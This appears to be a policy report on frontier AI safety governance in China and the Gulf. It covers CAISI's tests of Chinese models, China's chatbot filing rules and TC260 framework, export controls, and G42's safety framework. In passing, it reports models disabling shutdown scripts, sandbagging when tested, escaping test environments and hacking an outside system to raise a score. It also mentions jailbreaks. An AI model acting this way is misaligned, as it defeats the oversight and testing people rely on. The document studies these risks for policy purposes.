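CAISI has a political mandate, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". An article in Just Security cites CAISI's reports to argue for American action to "degrade China's AI developers", and calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak". CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 doesn't fully support that description, since the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests and resisted every public hijacking attack.

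CAISI's unfavourable results should be taken seriously, both because it also published such favourable ones and because of its methods. When it tested the April version of V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's, which included two that DeepSeek couldn't have trained on.

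To arrive at a figure in months, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability A for each model and a difficulty D for each task, so that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. On a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, that chance is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − D)/400))

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times as good, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI then found that the American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The method is reasonable but measures only ability, so V4 Pro's safeguards could be much more than eight months behind, or not behind at all.

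The Chinese testers have state backing or clients in the industry, and no obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad. Even so, CAICT rated nine of 15 Chinese models as medium risk in July 2025, according to ChinAI. Concordia AI, working for DeepSeek, also found that a DeepSeek model's safety declined sharply under jailbreaks, as CAISI had.

### What scores reveal about a developer

Testing a model's downloaded weights shows how the model behaves, but not what its developer did before releasing it. GLM-5.2 built exploits without once refusing. Z.ai may never have tested for this, or may have known and released the model anyway. CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, it listed hacking scores for GLM-5.2, so it had evidently run some hacking tests by then. Outsiders can't tell whether it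 ran any before releasing GLM-5.2 in June.

A model can also score well without much safety work by its developer. It may learn refusals from text that other models wrote, such as the answers from OpenAI's models in V3's training data. Training for content safety could teach it to refuse crude requests for help with crime, even if its developer has never considered severe risk.

CAISI needed only the published weights from Z.ai, so a government test does not mean that the developer has accepted third-party evaluation. DeepSeek did accept it, with Concordia AI.

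Changes between versions of the same model are more informative than a single score. Concordia AI compared the April and August versions of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found that safety had improved substantially, although the August version was still clearly worse than other companies' models at refusing to persuade people on harmful topics. Because the developer and the tests were the same, most of the improvement probably came from something DeepSeek changed in those four months, unless the August version was better at recognising when it was being tested.

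## What does the Chinese state require?

A Chinese company can't legally offer a chatbot to the public in China until the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has accepted its safety filing. Many Western safety researchers want their own governments to require checks before release too, but China's checks are almost entirely about content safety. No binding Chinese rule is known to make a developer test whether its model could help with a biological weapon, attack a network or resist being shut down.

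Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes Chinese AI policy as a set of layers that run from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Severe risks still appear mostly in the voluntary layers.

### How a chatbot gets its filing

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. It requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or promotes terrorism, among other things. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which is true of almost any public chatbot, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC.

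The measures don't cover a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the Chinese public. A developer can therefore run its most capable model internally for months without filing anything, and this may be the period that matters most for loss of control.

The tests come from TC260-003, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in February 2024. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that uses the same basic method, replaced it in November 2025. TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups: eight violations of core socialist values, nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven infringements of other people's rights, and two ways of being too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine.

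A Chinese company that wants to launch a chatbot must test both the training data and the chatbot's answers. Staff first read a random sample of at least 4,000 training items, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. They then write at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each other risk. When they put 1,000 of these questions to the chatbot, at least 900 of the answers must pass.

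The company also needs two banks of 500 questions each to test refusals. The first contains questions Heron should refuse, and it must refuse at least 285 of a sample of 300. The second contains questions Heron should answer, including some on China's political system, history and culture, and it may refuse no more than 15 of a sample of 300. Without the second test, the company could pass by making Heron refuse to discuss anything sensitive.

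The company sends its assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, together with its question banks, blocked keywords and data-labelling rules. Officials question Heron directly before the national CAC makes the final decision. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds Heron to a public list, which had 302 services by the end of 2024. The list includes each service's name, company, location and date, but no test results.

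Nothing in this process measures severe risk. TC260-003 tells providers to be careful with AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no question quota or pass rate for these risks. A conscientious company could put weapons questions under the terrorism heading, but the pass rates would still be far too loose. If 20 of the 1,000 sampled questions were requests for help with a weapon and Heron answered all 20, it could still score 98 percent and pass. An average works for content safety, where one offensive answer does limited harm, but not for weapons questions, because a single good answer about growing a pathogen could do a great deal of harm.

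Officials also test Heron as a service, with its keyword list and filters running. If the company later publishes the weights, people who download them get the model without the list or the filters.

### Labels, incidents, ethics committees and courts

The other binding rules add few requirements on severe risk. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. The labels help people recognise a fake video, but they don't address how dangerous a model is.

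Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content has to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. General rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require most network operators to report a serious incident within four hours. The incident rules would probably apply if an AI agent escaped from a test and damaged another company's servers, but probably not if a model deceived its testers without harming any system or data.

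The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the first Chinese national law of its kind to include an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethics rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China concluded that the revision added no new binding duties for AI developers, though regulators can now cite the article when they write rules that impose such duties.

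In April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions finalised rules on ethics review. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). An earlier draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that qualification. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts.

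This is the only one of these duties that applies before a company has built anything, so it could in principle stop a dangerous project, but it is hard to predict whether it will. CAICT, the state think tank that drafted the industry's safety commitments, and another state institute plan to write the supporting standards, including one on assessing ethics risks. If those standards mention weapons or loss of control, ethics committees will have to consider those risks. Otherwise they may focus on privacy and bias, as ethics committees elsewhere often do.

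Courts could also give companies a reason to test. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that an opinion from the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe compared with the user. A developer that had tested its agent thoroughly could use the records to show that it took care. But it would have less reason to publish them, because a bad result would help anyone who sued it.

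### Three versions of a framework

The state's fullest statement on severe risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued every September since 2024. Despite its name, it is a catalogue of risks with recommended responses for government and companies, rather than a developer's safety framework. The CAC guided the drafting of version 3.0, and 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists two research bodies under or close to the CAC, along with companies, among the drafters. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy.

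The three versions are SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards project, version 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, analysed for the Carnegie Endowment, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Their treatment of severe risk has become more specific each year:

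| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for weapons | AI could help non-experts design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, or produce cyberweapons | Extremists could learn about such weapons from models, which would weaken existing controls | Cyberattack gets its own heading, covering novices who give orders in plain language and agents that attack unprompted |
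| Loss of control | AI might one day gather resources, copy itself and seek power | A more prominent concern than in 1.0 | Models have already disabled shutdown scripts, hidden abilities from testers and broken out of test environments |
| Open weights | Flaws in a base model pass to models built on it | People may abuse open-source models | Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy |

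The biggest change is in how TC260 treats loss of control. In 2024 it mentioned the risk only as something for the distant future. By 2026 it was describing models that deliberately perform worse when they notice they are being tested, and one that hacked into a real outside system to improve its score. TC260 adds in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people need to watch whether its progress will outrun their ability to predict and control it. In version 2.0, TC260 had already added a principle of preventing loss of control, which calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. Most of this is familiar from Western system cards.

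TC260 also criticises closed models because their makers alone design the safeguards, under rules that outsiders can't see or audit and users can't adjust. That is a fair complaint about American companies, and it explains why a Chinese official might think open weights partly address safety worries as well as cause them.

The framework's nearest equivalent to a capability threshold is a system that grades risks by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Higher grades call for stronger measures. Only the level of intelligence concerns the model itself. A Western threshold applies to what a model can do, so a developer can check it before release. But a developer that plans to publish a model's weights can't know before release in what settings or how widely people will use it.

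The framework isn't mandatory, but regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He also expects companies that follow it to win more trust from customers. This makes it somewhat stronger than ordinary advice. If a company ignored the warning about shutdown scripts and its agent then disabled one in a hospital, a regulator could cite the framework against the company.

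Officials also admit that the checking is incomplete. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the CAC, as saying that China urgently needs regular professional testing of models' guardrails and for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a planned system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators do spot checks. If China built that system and applied it to severe risk, it would go further than most Western countries have.

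### From guidance to standards

TC260 has set up an AI safety working group, WG9, to turn such concerns into technical standards. Concordia AI, which tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro for loss of control, joined the group in 2026 and can now help write the country's standards. Plans for technical standards began to include frontier risks in early 2025, according to Concordia AI.

The committee's recent work is mostly about agents. A 90-page report in spring 2026 described 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. The proposals include standards for testing agents' security and classifying agent applications. As AI Safety in China notes, the report concentrates on near-term problems, such as leaked data and agents using tools without permission, but it also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. A standard based on those recommendations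 would address loss of control in practice, even if it was intended for problems with AI office assistants.

The industry ministry is building a separate test. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 one of the ministry's research centres began recruiting companies to help. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories. The filing standard also has 31 risks in five categories, so the ministry has probably reused that list. If so, the third year of government testing would start from a list with no category for weapons or loss of control.

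### CAICT's tests

CAICT has gone further than the filing standard. In April 2024 it launched its AI Safety Benchmark, which included questions about whether models showed an "appeal for power" or an "inclination for anti-humanity". ChinAI, a newsletter of translations by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, reported that the benchmark's first-quarter update a year later covered only hallucinations. It also reported that all 15 models in another CAICT comparison made things up more than 10 percent of the time. Ding first concluded that the benchmark had shrunk, but later found that CAICT had also been testing coding models in some detail.

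Among published state tests, those coding tests come closest to assessing severe risk. In July 2025, CAICT graded 15 models, including nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that most of the coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

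CAICT named the three companies but mostly didn't say which model produced each result. Anonymity helps explain why companies take part, since a bad grade doesn't damage their public reputation, but it also removes much of the pressure to improve. A bank choosing between two coding assistants can't tell which one CAICT rated as high risk, and neither can a hospital whose network someone might attack with it. The companies presumably know their own grades and may have responded with fixes that outsiders can't see.

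The same research shows how testers must divide their attention between content safety and severe risk. CAICT and Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes before it answers, and found sensitive categories in 6 percent of cases. ChinAI reports that they called this a "new type of content security risk". In another test, a Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content at a rate 200 percent higher when testers tried to manipulate it. The first result would mainly concern censors, but the second matters more widely because the techniques that draw out a forbidden slogan can often draw out instructions for an attack too.

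In late 2025, CAICT acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape human control, but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. The judgement was defensible at the time, and many Western engineers shared it, but it now looks dated given TC260's list of models that disable shutdown scripts.

For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their products, planned the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and public results. The tests cover subjects ranging from the safety of coding models to smartphones. One measures how autonomously an AI can write software, which Ding found especially interesting. A high score would appeal to most customers, but a developer would also need the result to judge whether its models could soon do AI research without supervision. Because companies choose whether to register and can use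 a certificate in marketing, the round probably attracts products that their makers expect to pass.

### Export controls on models

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 would require an export licence. The AI part covers 23 technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters.

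For developers, the most important part of the draft is its definition of an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the definition covers deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not API access, where the model stays on the company's own servers. A state media account said that websites and phone apps would also be exempt. A student in Nairobi could still use a restricted model through DeepSeek's app, but a company there might need Chinese approval to run the same model on its own machines.

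This is a sensible place to draw the line for safety, because a developer loses most of its safeguards once the weights are abroad. But the ministries drew it there to control technology transfer, and the draft does not protect against a criminal inside China who downloads the same weights.

The part of the draft most relevant to frontier safety deals with hacking. It would prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). These rules would clearly cover a dedicated hacking tool. It is much less clear whether publishing a general model that is very good at both tasks, such as GLM-5.3, would count as exporting the technology. If it did, a developer with a capable coding model would have to keep the weights in China, remove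 the ability or argue that the model falls below some threshold. The
last two options would require hacking tests, and the first might too. Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro before the draft appeared, and a strict reading would give every other developer a legal reason to do the same.

There is little sign so far that Beijing wants the catalogue read strictly. While it is still in draft, companies must register certain exports in advance. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad within a week of the proposal. Approval that fast suggests officials did not run long safety tests first, although they may have known the models already. Concordia AI headlined its analysis of the controls "not the end of open weight".

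Some Chinese scholars want rules much closer to a red line. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal from Chen Bing of Nankai University to let developers release basic models after a simple filing, require a security assessment for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive ones closed or nearly closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid developers to publish weights that could help someone work out how to make a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in computer systems. To comply with that ban, a company would have to run dangerous-capability evaluations before every major open release. By late July, state media were explaining the tiered approach to ordinary viewers, but it hasn't become law.

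In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) observed that Xi Jinping's July speech at the World AI Conference put openness first among four points and control second, and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. The speech also contained Xi's first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI specifically, though a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that it showed concern about alignment as foreign researchers understand it.

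### A general AI law

China has no single AI law. China's cabinet, the State Council, put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the 2025 plan, which included only a commitment to advance legislation for AI's "healthy development". Three groups of scholars have written their own drafts. Two state-media articles in April 2026 argued against a unified law, saying that conditions were "not ripe" and that it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology.

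The newest of the three draft laws, from Nanjing University, is 13 pages long and would leave the details to later regulations. It would ban some uses, such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and place duties on developers, providers, deployers and users. Its high-risk category covers AI in courts, hospitals, schools and infrastructure, as well as systems capable of "social mobilization" or "cross-border diffusion" that might cause systemic risk. A model that could design a virus might fall under the general wording about life and safety. But the draft has no separate category for frontier models, so developers would have to wait for the later regulations to learn whether they must test for that ability.

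Chinese rules also tend to become less strict between draft and final text. For example, the draft regulation on AI companions required a person to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal, but the final version, which took effect in July 2026, requires only "necessary intervention measures". The ethics rules are an exception, since their provisions on committees became stricter. Still, developers have reason to wait for the final version of an ambitious draft law before hiring specialists, such as biologists, to comply with it.

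### Does the state spread frontier safety or replace it?

Some observers expect the Chinese state to spread frontier safety practices to companies faster than voluntary pledges could. A regulator that can block a chatbot's launch has far more power over a developer than the hosts of a summit. Others think the state's role has the opposite effect, because companies that satisfy the CAC see no reason to do or publish anything more. The Future of Life Institute makes roughly this complaint when it criticizes Chinese developers for deferring to regulation.

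The evidence for the first claim is strongest on content safety. Companies built question banks, hired testers and trained their models to refuse because the filing required it, and every public chatbot must go through the same process. The state has so far issued warnings about severe risks but no requirements. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute in Beijing, told an interviewer that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming. In ChinAI's summary, that regulation depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

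The timing gives the claim a little support. Version 3.0 of the framework came out on 14 September 2026, and within ten weeks ByteDance had a preparedness unit, Tencent had published a system card and DeepSeek had paid for an outside assessment. But version 1.0 had already covered weapons and loss of control two years earlier, without any visible effect of this kind. The guidance also applies to the whole industry, yet only some companies acted, each in a different way. A mandate should produce more uniform behaviour. At most, the framework helped safety staff who already wanted these measures to get them approved.

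The second claim fits disclosure well. A company that files Heron gives officials thousands of test questions and a long report, while the public sees one line on a list. CAICT's anonymous grades follow the same pattern. After several years of this, managers could easily come to see safety results as something they give to officials. The small number of published results in the SemiAnalysis count is consistent with this.

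The filing does not replace a company's own tests for severe risk, because it involves no such tests by the government and does not require developers to run them. As far as outsiders can tell, if a developer leaves the risk of biological weapons to the regulator, nobody is checking for it. Officials may be demanding tests privately. The commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in 2026 to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and officials there raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. However, the known parts of those discussions concern keeping technology in China rather than testing it for danger.

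Regulation also does not stop companies from publishing. Tencent and DeepSeek file with the CAC, as Alibaba does, and both released detailed results in November without any known objection from officials. Preparing political question banks surely takes some staff time that could have gone into biology tests, although the same people also learn how to break a model's refusals, which is useful for both kinds of testing.

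How a mandate changes a company's practices depends on what it requires. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, whereas China's filing process requires them to report privately. A Chinese rule on severe risk with the same design as the filing process would lead to more testing but hardly any more public disclosure. Such a rule is most likely to begin in WG9's planned standards on agents. TC260-003 went from a committee document to a national standard in force in 21 months, and regulators were using it to judge filings well before the national standard took effect. If the agent standards followed the same path at the same speed, Chinese developers would have to test for some forms of loss of control by about 2028, and the CAC would be the first to see the results.

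## How far have Gulf developers gone, and why?

G42 is the only Gulf developer known to have published a safety framework. The Abu Dhabi technology group builds data centres, sells cloud services and develops AI models, including the Arabic Jais family. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit, which was the deadline for publication. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, also signed in Seoul but has published no framework. Humain, a Saudi state-owned company founded in 2025, has not signed.

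G42 also depends on American chips, which it can't buy without the US government's permission, so it is a good case for testing whether market access spreads safety practices.

### What G42's framework requires

The framework sets one capability threshold for biology and one for hacking, and METR quotes both in its March 2025 comparison of 12 developers' policies. A model reaches the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. It reaches the hacking threshold if it can automate powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage.

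G42 plans preliminary and in-depth tests for both biology and hacking. In biology, the preliminary tests are public benchmarks such as LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio. The in-depth tests compare the model's answers about weapons development with experts' answers, and might extend to trials in which people do safe laboratory work with and without the model's help. For hacking, G42 starts with public benchmarks and then checks whether the model can break into secured targets in a safe environment. The framework doesn't set threshold scores for any of these tests, so G42 has to judge for itself whether a model has reached a threshold.

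G42 also plans to test models trained on DNA, proteins and chemicals to see whether they could help design harmful new variants. METR quotes nine frameworks on biological weapons, and only G42's excerpt mentions such models. G42 works in molecular biology, so its staff seem to have adapted the framework to their business.

The safeguards come in two sets, each with four levels. The table draws on G42's own summary and on passages from the framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the French non-profit SaferAI.

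| Level | Deployment | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | Nothing special; open release is possible |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Theft highly unlikely, even by state-sponsored groups |
| 3 | Red-teaming, adversarial testing, phased rollout | Strong enough to resist concerted attempts with state support |
| 4 | Maximum safeguards | Nearly the same aim as level 3 |

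Before a model reaches either threshold, G42 must have level 2 safeguards in place for both deployment and security. If it can't meet the deployment level, it must restrict deployment, and if it can't meet the security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. Once a model reaches a threshold, G42 must also define a more advanced threshold with stronger safeguards.

These rules would stop G42 from publishing the weights of a model that reaches a threshold, because level 2 requires the company to keep the weights away from malicious groups. No Chinese developer is known to have set itself such a rule.

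The order of the deployment safeguards is odd, though. At level 2, even a determined user should not be able to get weapons advice reliably. Red-teaming is the obvious way to check this, but G42's summary lists it only at level 3, together with phased rollouts. Read literally, the framework would let G42 give everyone access at once to a model that could coach a beginner through making a bioweapon, as long as the model had filters and monitoring.

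A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees all this. G42 (2025) named four members, all of whom work for the company: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI. The chair, Andrew Jackson, was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that develops Jais, so he was responsible for overseeing models that his own business built.

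In a press release, G42 promised internal audits, annual external reviews and an annual public transparency report. It also said that its thresholds assess risks including autonomous decision-making. In the framework itself, however, autonomy and large-scale manipulation are only risks that G42 may add later, and neither of the two existing thresholds covers loss of control.

### Advisers and reviewers

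G42 wrote the framework with help from METR and SaferAI. Its staff began with a list of dangerous capabilities that included biology, hacking and autonomous operations in specialised fields. They then refined the list with the two groups, giving priority to capabilities that had a large potential impact and that G42 could measure and monitor. Autonomous operations didn't make the final list, which is surprising because METR specialises in measuring what AI agents can do by themselves. G42 also credited both groups with helping to shape its governance and its plans for reducing risk.

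METR and SaferAI, which had both advised G42 on its safety framework, later reviewed it. METR looked for nine common elements of such frameworks, including capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and a schedule for evaluations. It found all nine in G42's framework and in only four others, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI scored G42 at 24 percent, the third-highest of the 12 developers, after Anthropic at 34 percent and OpenAI at 33 percent.

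Neither review is independent, as SaferAI acknowledges about its own. METR recorded only whether each element was present, which leaves little room for favouritism. But an adviser who knows what a good framework should contain will probably suggest those elements to a client, and then find them when reviewing the client's framework.

SaferAI's detailed scores are more useful than its ranking, because some are very low:

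| What SaferAI looked for | G42's score |
|---|---|
| A risk committee at management level | 90% |
| Involvement of external auditors | 90% |
| A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short | 25% |
| A level of risk that the company will accept | 7% |
| Ways to show that a model is safe when other safeguards are not enough | 2% |
| Oversight by the board of directors | 0% |
| A named person responsible for each risk | 0% |

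G42 was the only developer to score above 25 percent for a management risk committee. Its overall governance score of 38 percent was second only to Anthropic's. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored twice as high as G42 on halting development.

SaferAI graded only what developers had written. G42 got 90 percent for external auditors because it promised to use them, and the score doesn't measure whether it has. The Future of Life Institute, which might have provided a second opinion, doesn't grade G42.

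### What G42 has done since

G42 gave itself six months to set up its governance and basic security, and another six to expand its safeguards and red-teaming. Continuous improvement was to follow, according to Cabral's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation risks*. By February 2026, the framework should therefore have been in full operation, and the first annual review and transparency report were due.

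Neither an external review nor a transparency report from G42 appears to be public. The review may still have taken place, since G42 promised to have one but did not clearly promise to publish the findings. The lack of a public transparency report is a clearer failure, because such a report only works if people can read it.

G42 doesn't seem to have revised the framework either. In a later version of its comparison, METR gives version numbers for the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none for G42's. In May 2026 G42's website still offered the framework for download without mentioning an update. The rules call for a revision once a model reaches a threshold, so G42 presumably believes none of its models has reached one. But G42 had also said it would regularly consider adding autonomy and manipulation to the framework, and it has announced no decision on either.

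The best evidence of G42's safety practice is the X-Risks Leaderboard, which it launched the day it published its framework. This open platform uses tests built at Inception to compare models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. That is more than most Chinese developers had published by then. But the framework has no cut-off scores, so a model's place on the leaderboard doesn't show whether it has reached a threshold. The leaderboard also covers chemistry, for which G42 has no threshold.

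It is also unclear which models the framework covers. In September 2025 G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Think, an open-weight reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The university's researchers reported how well it refused harmful requests and resisted jailbreaks in tests, but not whether it had reached either of G42's thresholds. Within hours of the release, a security researcher jailbroke the model using the reasoning it displayed. The framework refers to "G42's models", and G42 could argue that K2 Think belongs to the university. If that argument held, G42 could avoid its own rules by releasing its riskiest models through a partner.

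### The Technology Innovation Institute and Humain

The Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models and publishes their weights. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists it among six Seoul signatories that had not kept their promise to publish a framework.

The institute's reports on Falcon mostly compare the models' knowledge, reasoning, coding and command of languages with those of rivals. When the institute released Falcon Arabic in 2025, it stressed scores on Arabic benchmarks. In the documentation for the earlier Falcon 40B, it warned that the model would repeat stereotypes found online and told users to assess the risks before using it in a product. The institute isn't known to have published a test of whether any Falcon model could help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack.

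The Technology Innovation Institute can reasonably say that its models are no longer near the frontier. Falcon 180B was among the largest open-weight models when it came out in September 2023. The largest Falcon 3 model, from December 2024, has 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1 model, from May 2025, has 34 billion. But small models can still be useful to an attacker, and the institute could have kept its promise by publishing a short framework explaining why it considers its models safe.

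Humain is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It was founded after the Seoul summit, but it could have asked to join the commitments later, as other companies did. Its main language model, ALLaM, came from the Saudi government's data and AI authority. The notes published with a small open version of ALLaM leave developers to carry out thorough safety evaluations for their own uses. When Humain launched a chatbot based on ALLaM in August 2025, it promoted the chatbot's fluency in Arabic and fit with Islamic culture. Neither feature concerns severe risk, for which Humain has no known framework or published test.

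G42 has published a framework and done some testing, the institute has only made a promise, and Humain has done none of these.

### What the chip deals require

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to PR Newswire's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi’s G42 to Accelerate AI Development* (2024). The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. G42 signed the Seoul commitments five weeks later.

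The assurance agreement is the most likely place to find a written condition on model safety. Microsoft (2024) called it binding and said it would apply "world-class best practices" to the secure, trusted and responsible development of AI. The companies also committed to comply with American and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. There was a large body of existing law on trade and security, but in April 2024 no American law required developers to test their models for severe risk, and the European Union's AI Act was not yet in force. Best practices could include such tests, but neither company has published the full agreement. The press reported at the time that G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

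Later conditions were more specific about who could get at the chips:

| Decision | Published conditions on chips and security | Published conditions on testing models |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence for Microsoft's site in the UAE, late 2024 | Keep out people linked to China, countries under American arms embargoes and blacklisted organisations | None |
| Biden administration's rule on AI exports, January 2025 | Limits on chip numbers, secure data centres, and controls on exporting the weights of the largest closed models | None |
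| Agreement between the United States and the UAE, May 2025 | Strong protection against the diversion of American technology | None |
| Licences for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | None |

The January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration withdrew in May, came closest to frontier safety because it covered model weights, but its purpose was to keep those weights from China and other rivals. A company could protect its weights perfectly without checking whether the model could help someone make a virus. G42's framework also requires strong protection for weights, so a data centre that meets American export requirements would go some way towards meeting that part of the framework.

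The unpublished conditions could be stricter. The American government could also have made its wishes known without writing them down, and Microsoft could have done the same through Smith's seat on the board. But the published record shows that the government was mainly concerned with where the chips went and who used them.

### Chips, example or advice?

G42 had a lot at stake in getting advanced American chips, which may explain why it published its framework. In March 2025, about six weeks after the framework came out, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan visited Washington. Access to these chips was high on his agenda, according to Bridgemena's *Abu Dhabi Signs Sovereign Cloud Deal with Microsoft and G42*. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi signs sovereign cloud deal with Microsoft and G42* notes that he is both the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman. In May the two governments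 announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building. G42 had named Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as partners in its press release about the framework. All five design chips, and G42 would have had little reason to list them if it were writing only for safety researchers.

The date of G42's framework fits the Seoul deadline better than it fits the chip negotiations. G42 published it in early February, four days before the Paris summit, and Cohere and xAI also dated their documents to February. No deadline in the chip negotiations is known to have fallen at that time. The Biden administration's export rule had appeared three weeks earlier, probably too late to have prompted a document that took two outside organisations to prepare. Microsoft had also received its licence for the UAE site before the framework existed.

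The wording of G42's framework doesn't suggest that it borrowed from Microsoft either. G42 didn't use Microsoft's four risk grades, and it has no thresholds for chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons or advanced autonomy, all of which Microsoft covers. G42 describes a beginner with "only introductory biology experience", which most resembles OpenAI's 2023 framework, where the example of basic training is an introductory undergraduate biology course. Anthropic refers more broadly to people with a basic background in science and technology, and Google DeepMind to an actor with few resources. G42's separate levels for deployment and security resemble those in Google DeepMind's first framework.

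These similarities may exist because G42's staff emulated the leaders' documents directly, or because METR, which knew all those documents well, passed on their ideas in its advice. The advisers almost certainly had some influence on the text, because G42 says they helped choose which risks to include. Their influence doesn't explain why G42 asked for their help.

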